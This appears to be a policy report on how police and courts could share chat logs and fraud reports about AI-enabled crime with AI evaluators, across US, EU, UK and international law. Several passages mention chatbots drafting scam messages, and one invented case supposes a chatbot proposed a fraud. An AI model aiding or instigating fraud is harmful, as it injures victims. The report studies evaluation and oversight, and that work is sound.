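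Suspicious activity reporting is fast by the standards of criminal justice. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious activity, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The system's main weakness is volume. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, more than 12,000 a day. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, police or other agencies followed up a median of 4% of the reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because banks have an interest in showing that they are wasted effort and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, most reports clearly never lead to an investigation that would identify an AI tool.

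The search term also finds only what FinCEN has asked about. A bank that sees a new kind of AI-enabled fraud may describe it in its report without using a search term, and an analyst would then have to notice it among millions of other reports. The reports don't cover fraud that banks fail to recognise as suspicious, or crimes that involve no payment.

Incident databases can't simply import these reports, because American law makes them confidential. FinCEN could instead publish quarterly totals for the search term, broken down by type of fraud and by whether staff had examined an image, a video or a voice. A sudden rise in reports of fake voices would help police decide which cases to investigate and evaluators decide which tools to test, though the totals would not identify a model or prove that a criminal had used one.

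## What do privacy law and criminal procedure allow police to share?

Police collect evidence to solve crimes, and the law limits what else they can do with it. Suppose a man is awaiting trial for investment fraud and the police hold six months of his conversations with a chatbot. An evaluator wants to know how much the model helped him and asks the police for the logs. These contain his requests and the model's answers, along with messages from victims that he pasted in so the model could draft replies. Under American, EU and British law, whether the police can share the logs depends partly on who the evaluator works for.

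### The request in the United States

The evaluator could ask the provider first. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 (*Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* in the U.S. Code) forbids companies that offer communication services to the public to "knowingly divulge" the contents of stored messages. The Act lets them disclose messages to a government body in a life-threatening emergency, but it has no exception for research. The simplest way around the ban is to get the user's consent. A defendant awaiting trial has little reason to consent, but one who has been convicted might agree.

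The Act is less strict about records other than content, such as the dates when someone used the service, and bans their disclosure only to government bodies. A provider could therefore give those records to a private group like METR more easily than to a federal institute.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for email and remote data storage. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. Courts have treated traffic between people and websites as electronic communication for over 20 years, so prompts and answers should both count. The agent who sought the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* also concludes that the Act probably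 stops people from using civil subpoenas to get chats from providers.

However, on 3 December 2026, Judge Corley, a federal judge in California, found in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The finding concerns OpenAI's argument, and another court could decide differently if a company argued the point better.

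The Act's main ban on disclosure applies to providers, not to police who already have the logs. But under section 2707(g), officers violate the Act if they wilfully disclose certain records they obtained under it, except in the proper performance of their official functions. Helping an evaluator might fall within that exception, especially if the police force had a written agreement to do so, but the Act is unclear on this.

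The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, mainly affects how police get chat logs. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location records from Google, even though he had let Google collect them. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, caution that the case concerned location, not conversations. They think a 2010 appeals court ruling that requires a warrant for stored emails is a better basis for protecting chat logs, with *Chatrie* as additional support.

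A warrant also has to specify what police may look for. If officers searched the suspect's phone again because an evaluator was curious about the model, his lawyers could argue that the search went beyond the warrant.

Prosecutors almost certainly cannot share logs with an evaluator if they obtained them through a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. Rule 6(e) of the federal criminal rules forbids jurors, prosecutors and some others to disclose what happens before the grand jury, and its exceptions do not include research. In *McKeever v. Barr* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that judges cannot add exceptions, so it refused a historian's request for grand jury records from 1957 for a book about a professor's disappearance. Other appeals courts have held that judges can add exceptions, so an evaluator's chances would depend on where the grand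 jury sat.

One listed exception would help with more dangerous cases. According to the text of the rule published by Counsel Stack, prosecutors may tell appropriate government officials about a threat of terrorism to help them prevent or respond to it. A government evaluator might therefore learn how a model had helped a bomb plot, but not how it had helped a fraud. A private evaluator would not qualify in either case.

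### The request in the European Union and Britain

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, sets different rules for reusing police data depending on the purpose of the request. Police may reuse personal data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. For any other purpose, EU or national law must specifically allow the reuse, which is then normally governed by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law.

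Testing an AI model could fall under either the Directive or the GDPR, depending on who runs the test. The Directive's purposes include preventing crime, and it allows scientific use of data for those purposes. A police laboratory that checks whether a chatbot will help fraudsters therefore has a good case for using the logs. A university or an AI company running the same test would probably need both a legal basis under the GDPR and a law that lets the police hand over the data. Each member state writes the Directive into its own law, so the answer could differ between France and Germany.

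The logs may also contain sensitive personal details, because victims of investment fraud often confide in a scammer who has befriended them. Police may process data about people's health, sex lives or political opinions only where "strictly necessary". An evaluator who could learn the same thing from a summary would struggle to show that sharing the logs meets that test.

Replacing names with codes (which the Directive calls pseudonymisation) would not solve the problem, because the logs remain personal data at least for the police, who hold the key. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave officers location records without names, but the officers used the movements to narrow the list, and Google then identified three people.

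Britain wrote its rules to match the Directive while still an EU member, and Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* draws the same distinction between purposes. But the Act's list of law enforcement authorities includes ministerial government departments, and AISI is part of one. AISI could therefore ask for the logs as one law enforcement authority to another, if the purpose was preventing crime and the law authorised the sharing. According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that authorisation can come from common law as well as statute, but it must be clear and foreseeable. An independent evaluator would find it harder to get the logs, because its purpose is less likely to count as law enforcement.

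The British Act also bars research use that is connected with decisions about a particular person or likely to cause someone substantial distress. If AISI noticed a second suspect in the logs, it could not rely on the research provisions alone to send the name back to the police. This protection is sensible because "research" could otherwise become a way to search people's conversations for new crimes.

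Some of the British duties would improve the evidence, because they require much of what a good incident record needs. When police share data for law enforcement, they must include the information a recipient needs to judge whether the data is accurate and complete, and they must tell the recipient if it later proves wrong.

### What a pending trial adds

Even where privacy law allows police to share the logs, they have good reasons to wait until after the trial. Jurors might read a published study of the chatbot's lies and attribute the lies to the defendant. In Britain, publishing something that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to an active case can be contempt of court.

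The evaluator's own work could also become evidence. Prosecutors in Britain and the United States must give the defence material that could help its case. If the evaluator found that the chatbot had proposed the fraud and the man had at first resisted, the police would probably have to disclose that finding. His lawyers might want to see the test results and question the evaluator in court. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the AI company may not want to work with the police under those conditions.

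Courts can also seal evidence. The FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to the Grok chatbot from xAI, but the warrant is sealed, so Pfefferkorn could not tell which law the FBI had relied on. Lawyers may also argue over whether individual messages are privileged, meaning part of a defendant's confidential dealings with his lawyers. In June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records but left him free to claim later that some were privileged. In a separate case in February 2026, which The Law for Lawyers Today (2026) identifies as *United States v. Heppner*, a judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged.

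The man in the invented case is also innocent until a court convicts him. His requests might look like a plan for fraud when he was researching a novel, and a database that listed him as an offender could do him lasting harm. British and EU law require police to distinguish suspects from convicted people, victims and witnesses as far as possible. The victims' own interests continue even after a conviction. Many victims already stay silent out of embarrassment, and more might stay silent if they thought researchers would read their messages.

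All this adds to the detection lag. Suppose police seize the man's phone two months after his first fraud, prosecutors charge him four months later, and the trial ends a year after that. An evaluator who has to wait for the verdict gets the logs 18 months after the first fraud, or later if there is an appeal or personal details have to be removed. A short description of the method could have reached the evaluator about 16 months earlier.

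### Chat logs in civil lawsuits

Evaluators may sometimes learn more from a civil lawsuit than from the police. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI and Sam Altman cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons to keep the attacker's chat logs secret. Judge Corley ordered most of the logs released on 8 December, partly because the press had already reported much of their contents. The Canadian police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

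Corley also refused to remove some potentially sexual material, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor are a central issue in the lawsuits. Evaluators need to see a model's answers, which criminal courts rarely need to examine but which are the focus of a lawsuit against the company.

However, the ruling withholds conversations that contain "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. Corley gave the parties 14 days to meet about how to submit them under seal. Withholding the conversations is reasonable, since publishing the advice could help another attacker, but they are probably the best evidence in the case of what ChatGPT would do for a dangerous user. Evaluators will need a way to see such material without making it public.

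A copyright case offers one model. News publishers suing OpenAI wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and a New York court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the judge relied on OpenAI's removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting the use of the data.

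The second safeguard probably matters more, because people often reveal who they are in the conversation itself. Notebookcheck doubts that anonymisation can work for so many logs. The publishers originally asked for 120 million logs, according to Press Gazette. Most of the people whose conversations the lawyers can now read had nothing to do with the copyright dispute.

Authorities can also face long disputes over records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and in October the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

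### Sharing less than the full logs

Police can publish counts with little risk if they hide the small numbers. A force might report 11 frauds with cloned voices and seven with chatbots, and replace any number below five with a dash. But if it also gives a total of 20, anyone can work out that the dash stands for two. To prevent this, the force would have to hide a second number or round the total.

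Individual records are harder to protect, even without names. Suppose that a national database contains 1,000 AI-enabled frauds, spread evenly across every combination of the listed fields. With c possible combinations, the chance that no other record matches a given one is:

(1 − 1/c)⁹⁹⁹

| Fields in each record | Combinations (c) | Average number of other matching records | Chance that a record is unique |
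|---|---|---|---|
| 10 regions, 5 methods | 50 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 40 police forces, 12 months, 5 methods | 2,400 | 0.4 | 66% |
| The same, plus 6 age bands for the victim | 14,400 | 0.07 | 93% |

With the fields in the last row, a man who knows that his elderly neighbour lost money to a cloned voice in March could probably find her record and learn anything else it contained, such as how much she lost. Giving the region and year instead of the police force and month would largely prevent this for common crimes.

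Naming only a broad region anonymises rare cases much less well than common ones. The first fraud to use a new AI capability is the only one with its method, so it stands out however broad the region. The cases that would give evaluators the earliest warning are therefore the hardest to anonymise. Police could describe the method in these cases and leave out the place, the victim and the sum, but evaluators would then learn little about how well the method worked.

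An evaluator can study the logs more closely in a secure room, on a police computer with no internet connection. Staff check any notes before the evaluator takes them out. Police would still be disclosing personal data, so they would need the same legal basis as for sending a copy. The evaluator could try the suspect's prompts on an open-weight model inside the room, but trying them on a commercial chatbot would mean sending them outside.

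Police could also do the first part of the evaluator's job. A detective already authorized to read the logs could score the model's answers on AISI's six-point scale for usability, and send the evaluator only the score, the model's name and version, and the stage of the fraud. The evaluator could then write new prompts to test the same ability. Detectives aren't trained to grade AI models, so some scores would be wrong, but evaluators may still find a rough score during the investigation more useful than a full transcript two years later.

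Waiting for the verdict removes the risk to the trial, and by then much of the evidence may have become public in open court. But many defendants plead guilty, and then a court may never hear the details. After an acquittal, the police would need a stronger reason to share the defendant's conversations, and they should at least remove anything that links the defendant to the accusation.

### The civil liberties case against a wider channel

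Civil liberties objections apply to how cases are found as well as to what happens to closed case files. To find more cases, AI companies would have to scan more private conversations and send more of them to the police. As with referrals about violence, many of those reports could concern innocent people.

Police could also ask a company to identify everyone who had typed a certain kind of prompt. Pfefferkorn calls this a reverse prompt warrant and warns that it could spread as geofence warrants did. Police use geofence warrants, like the one in *Chatrie*, to request location data for every phone near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It eventually moved the location data onto users' devices so that it could no longer comply. The warrants for chat logs that Suarez and Mieczkowski describe each concerned a particular suspect, but the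 technology doesn't limit police to warrants of that kind.

The Google example should also worry people who want evaluators to have more data. If police overuse chat logs, AI companies may keep fewer of them, and evaluators would lose evidence that would have been available if police had shown more restraint.

Surveillance could discourage people from speaking freely. Suarez and Mieczkowski write that people treat chatbots as "diary, therapist, and lawyer at once". In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court held that warrants for search histories need especially close scrutiny because searches involve free expression. The argument is stronger for a long, personal conversation. Someone who fears a police report may not ask a chatbot about drug use or an abusive partner, and the people most likely to hold back include some who badly need help. These legal arguments don't show how many people would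 do so.

Where officers look also skews police records. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that tools which treat arrest records as a measure of crime can make racial bias worse, because police are more likely to learn of crimes by some groups than by others. Records of AI misuse could be skewed in the same way. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 fraudsters, of whom 200 use AI. If police search the phones of 40% of the fraudsters in one and 10% in the other, they will find about 80 AI users in the first and 20 in the second. An evaluator might conclude that AI-enabled fraud was four times as common in the first neighbourhood and design tests around the languages spoken there.

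Capability data doesn't need to include names, because an evaluator can study what the model did without knowing who the man or his victims were.

This is a good reply for evidence that police have already collected lawfully to investigate a crime, because sharing a score or a description of the method adds little to the intrusion the man and his victims have already suffered. It is weaker for full conversations, which can identify people without naming them, and for unusual cases, which are easier to recognize.

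Removing names doesn't justify scanning more conversations, because the company has to read a user's words before anyone can remove the user's name, and by then the user has already lost privacy. Removing names doesn't correct skewed records either, and removing details such as neighbourhood or ethnicity can make the skew harder to notice. The evaluator in the fraud case can therefore reasonably ask for a scored summary now and supervised access to the logs after the trial, but the value of those logs is a poor reason to monitor everyone else's chats.

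## What happens when the victim, the suspect and the AI company are in different countries?

Even where domestic law allows police to collect and share chat logs, the logs are often abroad. Suppose a retired teacher in Leipzig loses €80,000 in a fake investment to a man she met online. He works in a scam centre in Cambodia and writes his messages with an American company's chatbot. The German police can read all his messages to her on her phone, but his prompts and the drafts he rejected are on the company's servers, and his computer is in Cambodia.

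One of the suspect's messages to the victim ended with an offer to make the text "sound warmer", which he had evidently pasted in by mistake, so the police think he probably used a chatbot. He also emailed her a contract, and they guess that he opened his chatbot account with the same email address. Without a lead like this, they would not know which account to ask about.

### Asking the American company

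The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence under a treaty. A German request normally goes through the Federal Office of Justice to the U.S. Justice Department, whose lawyers ask an American judge for a warrant. This route covers prompts and outputs, but German authorities must already have enough evidence to meet the American standard of probable cause. In 2013, a White House review group estimated that such requests took about ten months on average. According to the legal news site Lawfare, the Justice Department and Europol agree that the transatlantic system cannot handle the number of requests for electronic evidence promptly.

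Account details are easier to get because American law lets companies give them to foreign police voluntarily. The police might learn the scammer's payment details and login times from them, but not what the model did for him.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route for some countries. It confirmed that American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever the data are stored. It also allowed the United States to sign agreements that let foreign authorities order data, including the content of messages, directly from those companies. Lawfare lists two such agreements, with Britain (in force since 2022) and Australia (since 2024), and negotiations with Canada. Foreign authorities cannot use these agreements to target Americans. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* notes that the Act supplements mutual legal assistance rather than replacing it.

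If the teacher lived in Leeds instead of Leipzig, British authorities could send the company an order for the scammer's chats. The British agreement covers data that a company stores or processes for its users, which seems to include chatbot conversations.

Germany has no such agreement, because the European Union's talks with the United States have stalled. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, draws on workshops with officials, academics and companies. Participants said the talks were well advanced before the American administration changed in 2025 and have been frozen since for political reasons. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) describes a memo of 23 November instructing American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. The memo may not bring an agreement closer, since France and the EU are considering protections against foreign demands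 for data.

The quickest way to get the chats might be for the FBI to open its own case, since the same scam centre has probably stolen from Americans too. The FBI would need a warrant, but it wouldn't have to go through a treaty. The Germans might still have to make a formal request to use the evidence in court, but the two forces could share leads in the meantime.

### Europe's ten-day orders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect on 18 August 2026, lets judges and prosecutors in one member state send orders to a company's office or legal representative in another. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* lists the deadline as normally ten days, or eight hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

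A prosecutor can order account details for any offence. An order for content needs a judge's approval and is generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud qualifies in Germany, where the maximum is five years. The Regulation defines content as any digital text, voice, image or other data apart from account and traffic data, so it would include both the scammer's prompts and the model's answers.

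It is unclear whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. Chatbot users usually communicate only with the provider's system, so coverage may depend on storage. A chatbot that saves years of conversations and uploaded files may well be covered, but one that keeps no history probably isn't.

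The scammer's location is a bigger obstacle. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023) limit access to data about services offered "to the user in the Union". Some companies divide their users in the same way. OpenAI (2024) states that its Irish company serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company serves everyone else. On a strict reading, a German judge could order the company to produce the teacher's own chats, which she could hand over herself, but not the scammer's. A court might read the Regulation more loosely because the same chatbot is offered in Germany, but the law is too new for this to be settled.

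Even an order that clears both obstacles could conflict with American law. Judge-Raza, a lawyer who advises technology companies, warns in *EU e-Evidence* (2026) that the Stored Communications Act may forbid them to hand over the content of communications, though the same concern does not apply to preserving it, because nobody outside the company sees it. A company can object on this ground, and a court then weighs several factors, a procedure that participants in the DFRLab workshop expected to be unpredictable. In December, however, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, much of the conflict would disappear for chatbots.

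Most member states also missed the deadline for a companion law on legal representatives, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices, passed its version only in July. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the system's rules provide less legal certainty and security than companies need.

### Two treaties waiting for ratification

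The Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty in force, has 82 parties, including Germany and the United States. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would let police ask foreign companies directly for account details and speed up requests between governments for traffic data. Its faster procedures would cover prompts and outputs only in emergencies.

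Four countries have ratified the Protocol, and it needs five to enter into force. A fifth ratification would not help the Leipzig police, because Germany and the United States have both signed it but not ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is much further from taking effect. It needs 40 parties, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, predicted after the signing ceremony in October 2025 that reaching that number should not take long. By late September 2026 more than 90 states had signed, but the Dutch Treaty Database listed only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Cambodia and Germany have signed, but the United States has not,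 so the treaty would not help any government get chats from an American company.

| Instrument | What the German police could get | Time | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Account details, prompts and outputs, through the U.S. Justice Department | About ten months on average in 2013 | In force |
| CLOUD Act agreement | The same, directly from the company | Should be much faster than mutual assistance | Britain and Australia only |
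| EU e-Evidence Regulation | The same, if it covers chatbots and users outside the EU | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | In force; may conflict with American law |
| Second Additional Protocol | Account details from the company, traffic data through governments, content in emergencies | About 30 days for account details | Not in force: four of five ratifications |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Evidence from Cambodia, but none from the United States | No fixed deadline | Not in force: three of 40 ratifications |

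### Will the logs still exist?

In its 2026 assessment, Europol attributes lost evidence partly to companies keeping too little data for too short a time. It wants them to align which data they keep and for how long. It also describes criminals who rent servers through chains of sub-leases in several countries, so a court order reaches an intermediary and produces late or incomplete evidence. Europol says cross-border judicial assistance is often too slow to take down fraudulent websites before a campaign reaches full scale.

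Europol also complains about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Encryption matters less in the Leipzig case because the teacher's phone holds both sides of the conversation, and a chatbot company normally has to process prompts unencrypted to answer them. It would mainly hide what the scammer and his managers wrote to each other.

AI companies differ in how long they keep chats. In 2025 OpenAI's general policy was to save ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then erase them within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason not to. Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations that its safety systems had flagged for up to two years. A scammer whose requests were flagged may therefore leave a longer record than one who only asked for translations.

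Suppose the man deletes his chats on the day of the teacher's last payment, and she goes to the police six weeks later. With a 30-day limit, the company could have erased the chats 12 days before her complaint. Neither a ten-day order nor a ten-month request would then recover them.

If the victim goes to the police within a week, the ten-month wait for legal assistance matters less, because the police can ask the company to preserve the data before they request it. Parties to the Budapest Convention have 24-hour contact points for urgent requests like this. A European preservation order, where one applies, lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. Once the prosecutor confirms that a request for the data is on its way, the company must keep the data for as long as it takes to handle that request. The evidence is more likely to be lost before the police first ask for its preservation than during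 the wait for legal assistance.

### Evidence from the scam centre

The scammer's computer could show which AI tools he combined and how many other people he was defrauding, but Germany would have to ask Cambodia for it. Germany could make that request without the new convention, because both countries already belong to a UN treaty on organised crime that provides for mutual assistance.

A treaty cannot make local police raid a compound that powerful people protect. In September 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a Cambodian senator, over the abuse of trafficked workers in scam centres. In May 2025 it sanctioned the Karen National Army, an armed group in Myanmar, which it accused of profiting from scam centres on land it controls. Myanmar's government has not signed the UN convention, and it could hardly carry out a request in territory that an armed group runs.

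The country with the best evidence of how criminals use AI may therefore be the least likely to share it, so the German police may have only the evidence from the victim's side.

Differences in criminal law also affect which cases become visible. Azerbaijan has told the UN that it will treat interference with data as a crime under the convention only if it causes serious harm, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, so a failed AI-run attack might not lead to a criminal case there. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The e-Evidence rules also sometimes let a member state block an order if the conduct is not a crime there.

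Foreign AI companies may also refuse to answer. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police without official approval, so a German request to a Chinese chatbot company could go unanswered if the Chinese government doesn't approve it. If the company has many users in the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation may require it to appoint a representative there, but a fine will only put pressure on the company if European authorities can collect it. If the scammer runs an open-weight model on his own computer, police have no AI company to ask for data.

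The public evidence is also skewed because countries differ in how much they publish. Hong Kong and Singapore regularly release scam figures, and American courts publish many case documents, while other governments release very little. Someone who collected every public case would probably overestimate how much criminals depend on American chatbots, because the companies that make them answer warrants and publish reports on misuse.

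### What Europol and INTERPOL can pool

Complaints about one scam centre can look like hundreds of unrelated frauds to the police forces that receive them. Europol's analysts search intelligence from member states and partners for links between cases, such as shared phone numbers, bank accounts and methods. INTERPOL connects police in 196 countries through shared databases and a secure messaging network. It also issues purple notices, which describe criminals' methods and devices and would suit a warning about a new AI tool.

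Europol and INTERPOL both let the country that supplied information restrict its use. Europol can share non-personal information with private bodies when this serves its tasks, but can send them personal data only in narrow circumstances. INTERPOL also limits what private organisations can see. If Germany consents, an evaluator might therefore receive a summary of how the scam centre used the chatbot, but almost certainly not the teacher's messages.

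Neither organisation publishes a structured record of the AI tools found in criminal cases. The indicators behind Europol's assessment cover criminal networks, their processes and infrastructure, their finances and their effect on society. An analyst could mention a chatbot under processes, but wouldn't be required to give its name and version. If member states added those two details to the reports they already send, Europol could compare AI use across countries without new legal powers.

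The annual assessment is also slow. The 2026 edition came out on 28 April 2026 (Riehle, 2026, *IOCTA 2026*), so a method police found in January 2025 would have taken almost 16 months to appear in it.

### The arguments over wider powers

Police want stronger cross-border powers because criminals can work across borders much more easily than investigators. Very few reported cybercrimes lead to a prosecution or court decision, which the Council of Europe blames partly on territorial limits. Faster cross-border orders would help most when investigators already know the account and the company, as in Leipzig. They would not help when police have no suspect account or when officials protect the suspect.

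The human rights objection to direct orders is that they bypass the American judge who would review the German request under mutual legal assistance. Under a European order, the company has a few days to decide for itself. It risks a fine if it wrongly refuses but, according to EU Monitor, is not liable to its users if it complies in good faith, so most companies will probably hand over the data.

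For most orders for content, officials in the country where the company has its office must also receive a copy, and they can refuse the order if it would clearly breach a fundamental right. But this check does not apply when the offence took place in the country that issued the order and the user lives there, as would often be the case when a government investigates one of its own critics.

The UN convention causes more alarm because its signatories include Russia, Iran and North Korea. CPO Magazine reports that critics warn it will help authoritarian governments more than crime victims. A government could call dissent a serious crime and ask another country for a dissident's messages. The other country may refuse if it has good reason to think the request is a response to someone's political opinions, but this protects the dissident only if officials recognise the political motive. Supporters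 reply that the treaty would bring together countries that otherwise have few ways to cooperate, which is a fair point in cases such as a German victim of a scam run from Cambodia.

None of these powers exists to help people test AI models. Under the recitals to the e-Evidence Regulation, authorities can issue orders only for a particular crime that has already taken place, and can use the personal data they obtain only for criminal justice purposes. Evaluators can learn about some foreign cases without these powers. For example, OpenAI chose to publish its accounts of Cambodian scam networks, and readers in Germany could see them immediately.
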